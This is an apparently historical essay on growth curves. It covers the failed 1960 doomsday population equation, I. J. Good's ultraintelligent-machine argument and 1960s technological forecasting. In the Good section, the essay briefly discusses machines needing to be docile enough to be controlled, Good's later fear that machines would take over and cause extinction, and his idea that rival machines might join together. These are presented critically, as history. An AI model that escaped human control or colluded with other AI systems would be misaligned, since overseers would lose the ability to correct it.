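The doomsday equation was published at an unlucky time. The table compares its results with current UN estimates, and the last two columns show average annual growth since the previous row.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Real population against formula | Growth by formula | Real growth |
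|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8% above | – | – |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.07 | 13% above | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5.05 | 8% above | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.89 | 6.17 | 10% below | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | 70% below | 6.7% | 1.2% |

(The formula figures are for the start of each year and the UN's for the middle, which makes little difference before the last row.)

Serrin's and Umpleby's titles both refer to the level of population, which was indeed ahead of the formula in 1975 and 1987. The growth rate was a better test, because a hyperbola requires the percentage rate to keep rising, and the real rate had stopped rising in the 1960s. By the mid-1970s it was lower than the formula's. The population stayed above the curve for almost twenty more years only because it had built up a lead while growing unusually fast.

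Figures available at the time already showed the population growing more slowly than the doomsday equation required. Keyfitz calculated that it would reach about 15 billion by 2050 if it kept growing at the same rate, which works out at 1.8 per cent a year. The equation requires 2.0 per cent for 1977. Such a small difference in one year would prove nothing, but by 1987 the equation required 2.5 per cent and the population was still growing at about 1.8 per cent.

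### Crossing the curve

The population's lead over the formula then disappeared quickly. Cohen (1992), in *How Many People Can Earth Hold?*, gives the UN's figure for 1990 as 5.3 billion, about 5 per cent above the formula. Moffett (1994), in *Population Question Revisited*, gives about 5.6 billion for the summer of 1994, below the formula's 5.7 billion. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, however, the mathematician Brad Willms of Bishop's University found the population still ahead of schedule in 1994, the halfway point to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993.

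These dates conflict less than they seem to, because around the crossing the formula's prediction was rising relative to the real population by about 1.5 per cent a year. Changing the population estimate by one per cent therefore shifts the crossing by eight months. Current UN estimates put the crossing at about the end of 1993, which happens to be almost exactly halfway between the article's publication and its predicted doomsday.

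After that, world population quickly fell behind the formula. The formula predicted the sixth billion for the start of 1996, the seventh for 2000 and the eighth for 2003. The UN marked them in 1999, 2011 and 2022. The fifth had come in 1987, so each new billion took eleven or twelve years, which is closer to linear growth than to any of the growth laws under debate.

### Fewer births

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. Before the 1960s, death rates had fallen rapidly as medicine, sanitation and food supplies improved, while birth rates in much of the world stayed high. World population growth therefore rose, peaking at a little over 2 per cent a year. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that the peak came just as the doomsday article appeared and that the global birth rate has roughly halved since 1960. The average woman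 had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now, according to James (2026), in *In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children*.

Fertility fell for several reasons, and demographers still argue over how much each one mattered. Parents whose children survived had less need of a large family. Schooling for girls, paid work for women, life in towns and modern contraception also lowered fertility. Some governments used compulsion, most notoriously China with its one-child policy and India with its mass sterilisations of the mid-1970s, but fertility also fell steeply in countries that did not.

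The population kept rising after its growth rate began to fall because the large generations born in the years of fast growth had children themselves. Moffett describes this effect, which made the slowdown easy to miss. In 1994 Moffett still wrote that the population would double by 2035 at the current rate. Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) reported that the demographer Wolfgang Lutz expected the population might reach 10.6 billion within eighty years but would probably never double again.

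The fall in births could be seen as the "peoplo-stat", or population thermostat, that von Foerster and colleagues wanted. They had asked for families of just over two children, and the average is now 2.2. Sciencing suggests a related idea, that people's ability to work together may have undone the equation. This has some merit, because knowledge of contraception and the example of small families spread through the same schools, cities and mass media that von Foerster's article had credited with speeding up growth. Communication can have either positive or negative feedback on population growth, but the equation allows only positive feedback.

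Unlike a thermostat, though, birth rates seem to have no setting. They have not levelled off at the replacement rate, the number of children per woman (about 2.1) that keeps a population steady in the long run. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis that found humanity as a whole is probably already below that rate for the first time. According to James, the UN does not expect this until around 2050. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who favour the earlier date, think the population will keep growing for about thirty years and peak around 2056, according to Bayushkina (2026) in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. If they are right, the logistic curve will not be the equation that replaces the hyperbola, because it never turns down.

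### Was past growth hyperbolic?

A law can describe two thousand years correctly and then stop applying, so none of this settles whether the equation was right about the past. A failed forecast for 2020, for example, is no evidence about growth in 1720.

The population record since the seventeenth century looks very much like a hyperbola. Discover gives about 0.5 billion people for 1650, 1.13 billion for 1850 and 2.5 billion for 1950, while the doomsday formula gives 0.50, 1.07 and 2.43 billion. The population slightly more than doubled in the first 200 years, again in the next 100, and again in the 47 years to 1997, when it reached 5.8 billion. Had the pattern held for one more step, the population would have reached some 12 or 13 billion by the early 2020s.

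Fowler (1983), working in the University of Oklahoma's physics department, reached the same conclusion in *Binary Population Growth Processes*. He found that estimates of world population fit an equation in which growth depends on the square of the population. The word "binary" in the title suggests a reason for the square. N people can form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a process that requires two people to meet, as a chemical reaction requires two molecules to collide, speeds up roughly as N². This is the coalition argument applied to pairs, and it has the same gap, since it also counts people who could never have met.

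The evidence for the equation is weaker before 1650. Nobody counted the world's population in the year 1000, and modern figures for it are reconstructions with wide margins of error. The better reconstructions suggest that the population grew faster in the last few millennia BC than in the first millennium AD, whereas a single hyperbola requires the growth rate to rise throughout. On a graph that runs to 1960, recent growth is so large that it hides this discrepancy. The close match since 1650 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the figures in Discover probably derive from Carr-Saunders and Willcox, whose estimates were used in the 1960 fit.

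A series of separate causes could also have produced the same curve. Farming, the spread of New World crops, industry and modern medicine each raised the growth rate, for reasons that had little to do with one another. A string of exponential stretches, each steeper than the last, would look much like a hyperbola on data this rough. Population did grow faster than exponentially for about three centuries, until the 1960s. It is a much stronger claim that one law with one cause governed two millennia of growth, and economists who returned to that claim after 1990 had to bring in better theory as well as better data.

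### 13 November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the predicted doomsday, there were about 8.3 billion people, the figure TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) had given in October. *Science* had marked the anniversary early with a news report and a Perspective by Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The news report, as extracted by Slashdot, cites the *New York Times* of 4 November 1960, which said that von Foerster had looked near the middle of the range of possible dates and found a convenient Friday the thirteenth. This partly explains the paper's title.

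Birchenall's *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* calls the failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". The equation was fitted to twenty centuries of population estimates, but its doomsday date depends almost entirely on those from the most recent century. Moving the date by five years changes the formula's population for the year 0 by a quarter of one per cent, too little for historians to detect, while its figure for 1960 changes by more than 7 per cent. Ancient estimates helped to fix the shape of the curve, but the estimates that fixed the date came from exceptional decades, when deaths were falling and births had not yet followed.

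Replying to Birchenall in early November, Rocha credits him with recovering the article's innovation as a model and its run of successful predictions, but complains that he missed the humour. Rocha reads von Foerster as expecting social, biological or ecological limits to bring population under control. This reading makes von Foerster sound more prescient than the 1960 article supports, since it called such control "extraordinarily difficult".

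Joel Cohen told Gibbs, for *Newsweek*, that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children, and "That's what has happened." This criticism of the equation is accurate. Its growth rate depends only on the number of people alive, so a population can leave the curve only if the equation stops holding. The criticism is a little unfair to von Foerster and his co-authors, who had pleaded for smaller families. They thought society would have to engineer that choice, but families mostly made it privately.

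## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design a machine cleverer still, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would only have to start this growth, whereas world population left the doomsday curve because people chose to have fewer children. Good's background was in codebreaking, early computing and British research on the brain. The paper's bibliography lists more than a hundred works, including one from a volume on self-organization that von Foerster co-edited. It omits the doomsday article and Ulam's memoir of von Neumann.

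### Bletchley Park and the Ratio Club

During the Second World War, Good worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. *The Ratio Club* (Husbands and Holland, 2008) describes him as the main statistician there under the mathematicians Alan Turing and Max Newman. Turing had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer before the war. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports that Good and Turing talked at Bletchley about intelligent machines and an automatic chess player.

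After the war, Turing and Good both joined the Ratio Club, a cybernetics dining club that the neurologist John Bates founded in London in 1949. Bates wanted people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared", and he barred professors so that members could argue freely. The club had twenty-one members, who usually met in a hospital basement for food, beer and a talk. It met regularly until 1955 and held a reunion in 1958. Turing joined after the first meeting and Good somewhat later, according to Wellcome Collection's *The Ratio Club*. *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* records that one of Turing's talks to the club was on "Educating a Digital Computer".

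The club's founding members included W. Ross Ashby, the psychiatrist who later moved to von Foerster's laboratory, and Grey Walter, a brain-wave specialist who built the first autonomous mobile robots, small "tortoises" with electronic nervous systems. Husbands and Holland write that the club focused mainly on the brain sciences, whereas American cybernetics was more mathematical and soon spread into the social sciences. Good's 1965 paper fits this description. It cites at least six other members, including Ashby, Walter and the anatomist D. A. Sholl, whose book supplied Good's figures for the human cortex.

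The idea of the explosion probably dates from the club's years too. Good's later papers cite a book review he published in 1951 for the idea. His *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the published version of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, already describes an "explosion" of machine design. Barrat traces the idea to 1960, when IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network developed several years after the 1951 review.

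### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

The nearest forerunner in cybernetics is a proposal by Ashby. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, started from the observation that intelligence tests had found nobody with an IQ above 200. Looking for a cleverer leader was therefore as hopeless as breeding stronger slaves would have been for the Romans. The steam engine had solved the problem of muscle by letting a small effort control a large source of power. A modern workman might have a thousand horsepower available, about ten thousand times what his own body could supply. An amplifier of the same ratio for intelligence, Ashby wrote, would give its user an IQ of a million. (IQ ranks people against one another, so the figure can't be taken literally.)

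Ashby's design rests on his view that intelligence is selection. Producing answers is easy, since a long enough random sequence contains all of them. He calculated that the molecular collisions in a cubic centimetre of air, read in a suitable code, produce a given short equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. On his view, a mathematician's intelligence lies in selecting the equation and rejecting everything else.

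A person can also select something that does further selecting. A gardener who picks a sieve has not examined any stones, but the sieve separates them from the soil. Or suppose Ashby knows two plumbers and decides to ring one of them, which is one bit of selection. His secretary then finds that man's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is 15.6 bits. Ashby concluded that a machine could select more than its designer had, and so could be more intelligent. The plumber example also shows a weakness in the measure, because looking up a number does not take more intelligence than deciding whom to call.

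To solve an economic problem, the designer would connect the economy to a machine that could come to rest only under certain conditions. Ashby suggested fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. Until those conditions held, the machine would keep feeding random changes into the system. He had already built a small device on this principle, the Homeostat, which tried random settings until its four needles stayed centred.

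A random search takes too long if it has to try whole combinations. If a solution has a thousand components with a hundred possible values each, there are 100^1000 combinations, more than any machine could try. But if each component can be settled separately, 100,000 trials are enough, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby thought that social and economic systems often split into parts in this way, though he admitted that nobody had properly explored the question. The assumption is doubtful for an economy, where wages, prices and investment all affect one another.

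Time's *Intelligence Amplifier* likened Ashby's device to the engine of a bulldozer, which amplifies its driver's muscles. Like a bulldozer, Ashby's machine doesn't build a more powerful version of itself. It runs on negative feedback, so it stops once the error is gone. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem also took up the amplifier in the 1960s. Good very likely knew of it, because he cites other chapters from *Automata Studies*, the collection that contained it. But the Ashby work he cites is a different book, and his 1965 paper doesn't credit the amplifier as an influence.

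### The argument in steps

Good's argument is short enough to set out in full:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. If humans designed the first one, it could therefore improve on their work, which means designing a machine better than itself. The new machine could do the same, and so on.

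Good goes directly from the third step to the explosion, so the fourth step is a reconstruction. It works by repetition, since each machine is better at design than whoever designed it and so should be able to produce something better than itself. This holds only while better designs remain to be found. The definition in the first step cannot guarantee that, or that anyone will ever build the first machine.

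The loop is positive feedback, since greater ability produces better designs, which produce still greater ability. Unlike von Foerster and his co-authors, Good did not fit a curve to data. His argument therefore contains no date that could prove wrong, but also no estimate of how fast the machines would improve. It leaves out how large each improvement is, whether the next is harder to find than the last, and how much time and material each machine needs. A new machine has to be built as well as designed, and Good expected the first one to need an education much like a child's.

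Good had considered some of these difficulties in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a slightly higher price, "the baby Newton". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. A note in the essay raises the possibility that a brain above a certain size would be impossible to organize, as some businesses are. Good thought it "odds on" that there was no such limit, and suggested that specially bred human geniuses might overcome it if there was. An editor's note adds that some scientific problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time.

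The 1965 paper gives a rough estimate of the cost of going from a human-level machine to an ultraintelligent one. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good replied that if such a machine were possible, a machine costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation for this estimate, and it does not cover later improvements. His argument does not fully support his statement that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

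### When does the sequence run away?

A simple model, which is not Good's own, shows how much the missing quantities matter. Let the first machine have ability 1, and let each generation multiply ability by r. A machine of ability A takes T/A years to produce its successor, so a machine that is twice as able works twice as fast. The successive generations then take

T, T/r, T/r², T/r³, …

years. If r is greater than 1, these times shrink by a constant factor and add up to a finite total:

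Total time = T × r/(r − 1)

If the first redesign takes ten years and each machine is twice as able as the last, the steps take 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 years and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 20 years. If each machine is only 10 per cent better than the last, the total is 110 years. If the machines don't improve, every redesign takes ten years and the total grows without limit.

When r = 2, the growth is again hyperbolic. Ability is 1 with 20 years left, 2 with 10 years left and 4 with 5 years left, so at each new generation it equals 20 divided by the years remaining. The doomsday equation has almost exactly this form, with people in place of ability. The model also becomes absurd in the same way, because its twenty-first step allows only about five minutes to design, build and test a new machine.

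Small changes to the assumptions remove the singularity. In every case below, the first machine takes ten years to design its successor.

| Assumption | Years for successive steps | Total time for endless steps | Growth of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability doubles each time | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … | 20 years | Hyperbolic |
| Ability doubles, and each design is 1.5 times as hard as the last | 10, 7.5, 5.6, 4.2 … | 40 years | Faster than exponential |
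| Ability doubles, and each design is twice as hard as the last | 10, 10, 10, 10 … | Infinite | Exponential |
| Ability doubles, and each design is three times as hard as the last | 10, 15, 22.5, 33.8 … | Infinite | Slower than exponential |
| Ability doubles, but each machine also takes a year to build | 11, 6, 3.5, 2.25 … | Infinite | Exponential in the end, doubling about once a year |
| Ability rises by the same amount each time (1, 2, 3, 4 …) | 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 … | Infinite | Close to exponential |
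| Ability rises by 100%, then 50%, 25% and so on | 10, 5, 3.3, 2.7 … | Infinite | Levels off at about 4.8 |

Rising difficulty makes the total time infinite only if it at least cancels the gain in ability. A fixed building time for each step, however short, always makes the total infinite, because infinitely many steps of at least that length can't fit into a finite period. In the row with equal gains, the steps keep getting shorter but their sum still grows without limit, so shrinking intervals between inventions are not enough to show that a singularity is coming.

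Good's claim that machines would far surpass human intelligence does not require a singularity, because exponential growth would have the same result, only later. Even doubling once a decade multiplies ability by about a thousand in a century. The last row, in which machines improve for a while and then nearly stop, is more of a threat to his claim. His argument does not establish which row is closest to the truth.

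### The brain theory

Good's argument that someone could build the first ultraintelligent machine rested on a theory of the brain, which takes up far more of the paper than the intelligence explosion does. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a single thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that keep one another active for up to about half a second. Good added "subassemblies", smaller and more tightly connected groups that typically stay active for about ten seconds after the assembly breaks up. They help determine which assembly fires next.

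He used the theory to explain how some people can recite hundreds of digits of pi. They need to remember more than the last digit to know what comes next, because the same digit is followed by different ones in different places. The last six digits are enough, as long as no run of six occurs twice in the stretch they have learned. If each digit leaves subassemblies that fade at different rates, the brain still holds a trace of all six and of their order.

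Neurons that excite one another might activate the whole cortex. Good assumed that a central control region prevents this by sending out more inhibition as activity rises. His theory includes this negative feedback within the individual brain, but nothing similar to limit the sequence of ever better machines.

The theory also led him to argue that the machine must work with meanings. People remember what they read long after they have forgotten the wording, and Good explained this by saying that meanings need fewer connections. If every proposition could be worded in a hundred ways, linking two propositions by their wordings would require 10,000 connections, while linking them by their meanings would require one. He expected an artificial neural network to learn meanings through reward and punishment, with its connections strengthening or weakening at random in small steps. He thought most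 of the struggle would be to reach the intelligence of an ape.

Good called all this speculative, and it supports only the possibility of the first machine, not any claim about how fast later ones would improve. Ultraintelligent machines would design those, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. Some of his engineering now looks quaint, such as the tiny radio transmitters he proposed for linking artificial neurons. But Barrat remarks that Good's bet on very large neural networks turned out better than he could have known.

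### Costs and dates

In the paper, Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", his own unit for a million times the worth of John Maynard Keynes to the world, but added that "the sign is uncertain". The economist C. F. Carter had put Keynes's worth at £100,000 million or more.

Simulating every neuron of a human brain, at ten dollars each, would cost about $100 billion. Good doubted that anyone would provide more than £100 million (a thousandth of a Keynes), or about $280 million at the time. By his own figures, the budget was about 350 times too small. Better design might close the gap. He guessed that a well-designed machine with a billion components might do as well as a carelessly designed one with ten trillion, and cited Ashby for the idea that many kinds of machine could behave intelligently if they had enough connections.

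Good's predicted dates were also guesses. In the 1959 lecture he guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5 (roughly 1972 to 1989), provided that it came within a century at all. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the whole development. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century.

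In the 1959 lecture, Good also explained why he expected the change to be abrupt. He thought a mechanical brain would be of little use until it approached a critical size, so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He favoured research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

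### Docility and extinction

In his most famous line, Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Writers who quote it often omit his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. The condition is nearly circular, because only a machine already under some control could be relied on to give that advice honestly. Good did not explain how to build such a machine.

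In 1959 Good wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. Vinge later complained, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. This criticism is fairer to the 1965 paper than to the 1959 lecture, but even in the paper Good mentions that humanity might become redundant, and he asks whether a machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle an obsolete one.

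Good opens his paper by claiming that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He did not name the threat he had in mind. Barrat suggests the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, and sees a possible link with Bletchley Park, where machines had already helped to defeat a mortal enemy. This is plausible, but Barrat concedes that nothing directly connects Good's war work to his idea of an intelligence explosion.

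In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat found it years later among papers he had received from Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it Good described his sentence about survival as a product of the Cold War and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He called people lemmings and thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

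Barrat calls this a U-turn. It certainly reverses the sentence, though Good had listed extinction as a possible outcome since 1959. His view of international rivalry had changed more. In 1962 he had supposed that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would probably decide to join together, which might lead to world government.

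## Price, Platt and the technological forecasters: curves that level off and curves that do not

Good described a mechanism for runaway growth but had no measurements. Other writers of the 1960s collected figures for scientific journals, travel speeds, particle energies and bombs, but offered little in the way of a mechanism. Most of their curves rose exponentially or faster. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, and the biophysicist John Platt expected such curves to level off into S-curves. Technological forecasters, many of whom worked for the US armed forces or for industry, were more willing to extend the trend because they noticed that a new invention often took over where an old one levelled off.

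### Price's "scientific doomsday"

Price found his subject by accident in 1947, when he agreed to store a set of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* at home, stacked the volumes by decade and noticed that their number doubled about every fifteen years. In a 1951 paper, he looked for the same pattern in mathematical work on determinants, using Thomas Muir's bibliography. The total number of papers had grown exponentially from about 1760 to 1880. Price drew no firm conclusions from the part of the curve below ten papers because the sample there was too small.

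*Little Science, Big Science* (1963), which grew out of lectures at Brookhaven National Laboratory, extended the claim to science as a whole. Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, quotes Price's "fundamental law" that the number of journals doubles every 10 to 15 years, which Price thought had held since the early eighteenth century.

Over 300 years, doubling every fifteen years multiplies science by about a million, while doubling every ten years multiplies it by about a billion. Price mixes the two rates in his 1965 summary. He gives the growth as both 7 per cent a year and a factor of ten every half century, but 7 per cent a year comes to a factor of nearly thirty in that time. In their foreword to *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield give his estimate as five orders of magnitude in three centuries, which means a doubling every eighteen years.

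Price also pointed out that rapid exponential growth keeps most of the scientists who have ever lived at work at any given time. If the number of people who have ever entered science doubles every 15 years and a career lasts 45, three doublings fit into one career, so seven-eighths of all the scientists who have ever lived are at work now. The fraction would have been the same in 1860 or 1760, because an exponential curve grows by the same proportion in any period of a given length. Such figures therefore did not show that the 1960s were exceptional, though people at the time liked to quote them as proof.

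Price showed with simple arithmetic that this growth could not continue. If science grew by another factor of a hundred, there would be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. At his doubling times that would take between 66 and 100 years, so he put "scientific doomsday" less than a century away. Research spending faced a similar limit. Platt (1965), in *The Step to Man*, put American spending on research and development at $20 billion, or 3 per cent of the nation's resources. If it doubled every ten years and the economy every twenty, research would absorb the entire economy in about a century.

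Price concluded that science follows a logistic curve. According to Platt, Price and Stevan Dedijer of the University of Lund thought that American research spending was already starting to pass the midpoint. Price's argument for a ceiling is strong because it relies only on the fact that there can't be more scientists than people, whatever the shape of the curve. But it gives little indication of where the ceiling is, since science could level off at almost any point before everyone worked in it.

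Publications have not levelled off as Price predicted. Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, quoted in Digital Scholarship's *The Price of Big Science*, find that they still appear to follow an exponential curve. Bornmann and Mutz (2015), in *Growth rates of modern science*, found that the annual growth rate rose from less than 1 per cent before the mid-eighteenth century to 2 or 3 per cent up to the interwar years and 8 or 9 per cent by 2010. They estimated these rates from the references in modern papers, which probably exaggerates recent growth because new papers disproportionately cite recent ones. Price (1965) had himself described this pattern, with a half-life of two or three years. *Publication growth in science* reports that none of the competitors to his logistic model is generally accepted either.

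### The envelope curve

Price described one way growth could continue after saturation, which he called escalation. When one S-curve flattens, another may start from its top. An envelope curve is the line drawn over the tops of such a series, and it can keep rising even though every curve beneath it levels off.

Ralph Lenz, an engineer in the US Air Force's Aeronautical Systems Division, brought trend curves to military planners in a 1962 report, *Technological Forecasting*. He also used one trend to predict another. Transport aircraft reached each speed some years after combat aircraft did, so he could forecast transport speeds from the record of fighters and bombers. Erich Jantsch, an Austrian astrophysicist, surveyed the growing profession's methods for the OECD in *Technological Forecasting in Perspective* (1967). He separated exploratory forecasts, which start from present knowledge,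 from normative ones, which start from a goal and work backwards. In 1969 the field got its own journal, where François Meyer and Jacques Vallee published their hyperbolic curves in 1975.

The physicist Robert Ayres argued for forecasting with envelope curves in *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning* (1969). He thought that specialists who add up the possible improvements to existing components usually forecast too little progress, because they can't include future inventions. An envelope curve accounts for these inventions indirectly, by assuming that they will keep arriving at the same rate as before.

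Particle accelerators are a good example. Price used them in his book, following a chart by the physicist Enrico Fermi. The energies below are the round figures Platt took from it.

| Period | Top energy (electronvolts) | Leading machine | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1920s | 500,000 | Direct high-voltage tubes | Insulation breaks down and sparks |
| 1930s | 20 million | Cyclotron | Fast particles gain mass and fall out of step with the voltage |
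| About 1950 | 500 million | Synchrocyclotron | The solid magnet becomes too heavy and expensive |
| 1960s | 30 billion | Synchrotron | The size and cost of the ring |

Counting a machine for 50 billion electronvolts then under construction, accelerator energy had risen by a factor of 100,000 in 35 years, or tenfold every seven years. None of the limits in the last column is visible in that overall trend. Hans Bethe and Morris Rose correctly worked out in 1937 why the cyclotron would reach a limit, but anyone who applied that limit to the whole field would have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand within thirty years.

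The envelope has its own weakness because people draw it afterwards, over the technologies that succeeded. It gives no reason why the next one should arrive on time. Platt asked whether new inventions could raise accelerator energies by another factor of 100,000 over the following 35 years, and reported that many physicists doubted it because of the cost.

Whether accelerator energies levelled off depends on how one measures them. By 2000 the most energetic beam, at the Tevatron near Chicago, had reached about 900 billion electronvolts, only 18 times the energy of the machine Platt had mentioned. But the Tevatron fired two beams at each other, which wastes much less energy than firing one beam at a stationary target. To match its collisions, a single beam hitting a stationary target would need about 1.7 million billion electronvolts, or 35,000 times the energy of Platt's machine. By that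 measure, energies had nearly kept up with the old trend until 2000, but they have since fallen well behind it. The Large Hadron Collider had raised the equivalent energy about sixtyfold by 2022, while keeping to the trend would have required an increase of more than a thousandfold.

### Stine's vertical lines

G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer who also wrote science fiction, published an article on trend curves in *Analog* in May 1961. "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" complained that writers imagined less progress than the curves projected. Stine's curve for the speed of crewed vehicles turned vertical around 1982, which implied that they would by then travel at nearly infinite speed. His curve for life expectancy implied that anyone born after 2000 would live for ever, barring accidents.

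Extrapolating an ordinary exponential leads to much the same absurdity, but later. Chuck Yeager flew at about 700 miles an hour in 1947, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth at about 17,500 in 1961. Between those flights the speed record doubled every three years. At that rate, it would have reached the speed of light in about 2007, after fifteen more doublings. The crew of Apollo 10 reached nearly 25,000 miles an hour in 1969, and nobody has gone much faster since.

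Stine's article gives good reason to doubt his method, because a curve that passes the speed of light obviously no longer reflects whatever made it rise. Science fiction writers were confident forecasters too. *Futurism, Futurology, Future Shock, Climate Change* (Potts, 2018) describes a 1963 *Playboy* discussion in which twelve authors, including Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, predicted stations on the Moon in the 1970s and the conquest of human disease. But Stine's article did bring the forecasters' graphs, including those that rose to infinity, to readers already used to imagining radical change.

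### Platt's one great step

Platt looked at many of the same trends as Stine and concluded that they were nearly over. He presented the argument in a talk to chemistry teachers in September 1964, published it in *Science* in August 1965 and made it the last chapter of his book *The Step to Man* (Platt 1966). At the time he was a professor of biophysics and physics at the University of Chicago. He later moved to the University of Michigan's Mental Health Research Institute, a centre of general systems theory since the 1950s. He was its associate director by the time the geneticist and newspaper columnist Lederberg discussed his work. His colleagues there can't have given him the idea of a plateau, since he had published it before he arrived.

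He went through the trends one at a time:

| Field | Growth according to Platt | Why he expected a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator energy | 100,000 times in 35 years | Cost |
| Computing | Roughly 100,000 times in 20 years | Signals cannot travel faster than light |
| Travel | From 60–70 to 17,000 miles an hour in a century | Anything faster is in orbit |
| Communication | Sight and sound anywhere on Earth within two seconds | Only the networks remain to be extended |
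| Bombs | A million times in about a decade | Several smaller bombs destroy more |
| Population | Doubling every 30–40 years, against 30,000 in the Palaeolithic | Birth control or famine |

These reasons are not equally good. One rests on the speed of light, which is a physical limit, and another on the budget for accelerators, which is a political choice. Platt's reason for communication, a judgement about what people would find important, has aged worst. Extending the networks, which sounded like a detail in 1965, became the main development in communications over the next sixty years. His judgement about travel was much better. He doubted that cutting a journey round the globe from a day to six hours would ever matter as much as the change from months to a day had, and most airliners still fly at about the 600 miles an hour he gave for 1965.

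The book's own first chapter undercuts the idea that information technology was close to its limits. In it, Platt describes the physicist Richard Feynman's proposal to write with an electron beam, which could shrink a page by a factor of 100,000 in each direction. All the books in the world's libraries would fit inside the head of a pin. Platt imagined readers calling up any page on a television screen at home. He saw room to improve text storage by ten orders of magnitude, but found it "a little hard to see" how more powerful computers could change people's lives as much as existing ones had.

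Platt expected so many plateaus at about the same time because he thought power, communication and control support one another. They had grown together, he argued, and were now joining humanity into a single interconnected society, which can happen only once. He compared the process to adolescence, and to the shock-front ahead of a supersonic wing, a thin layer where temperature and pressure jump from one level to another. He thought his own generation was living through perhaps the fastest change in human evolution, "either past or to come", and that humanity would be through it in thirty or forty years, if it survived.

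Mutual support is a strange basis for a plateau, because it is positive feedback. Another chapter of the book compares science to a fire that feeds itself. If each trend speeds up the others, we would expect growth to accelerate until something outside the loop stops it. That something has to come from Platt's list of limits, which are largely unrelated to one another. The size of the Earth ends the race for travel speed but has no bearing on computers. Platt's comparison with a growing boy doesn't help either, because a civilization hasn't evolved to stop growing at a certain age as a boy's body has.

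Platt expected scientific knowledge and biological technology to go on developing indefinitely, even after other kinds of change stopped, and thought people would eventually redesign their own hearts, eyes and genes. Like later accounts of the singularity, his step combines a fast transition with a transformed humanity afterwards, but he expected life after the transition to be calmer. In the stable population he described, where people live to 80, half would be over 40 and only a fifth under 15, and adults would have time for painting and for laboratories at home.

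Nuclear war was Platt's main reason for doubting that anyone would see this. He wrote that some people estimated the "half-life" of humanity at 10 to 20 years, meaning that repeated crises would add up to an even chance of extinction in that time. He admitted that nobody could test the number. Taken literally, it gives humanity a 1.5 to 12 per cent chance of surviving from 1965 to 2026. Platt treated the danger as another temporary peak, because people would soon either reduce the risk or die out.

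By 1969 Platt sounded more urgent. In his article "What We Must Do", in a passage that Cauthen reprints in *Christian Biopolitics*, he compares humanity to a rocket on its launching pad, whose engines may shake it to pieces before it can steer. The article became famous for its list of changes over a century. Platt wrote that people had multiplied the speed of communication by ten million, the speed of travel by a hundred, the speed of handling data by a million, energy resources by a thousand and the power of weapons by a million.

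Each figure in Platt's list is the ratio of a quantity's values at two dates, rounded to a power of ten. The ratio shows how much the quantity changed but not the shape of its curve, since an exponential, an S-curve and a hyperbola can all pass through the same two points. Later writers could therefore cite the list in support of endless acceleration, although Platt used it to explain why the next decade would be dangerous and why a plateau might follow.

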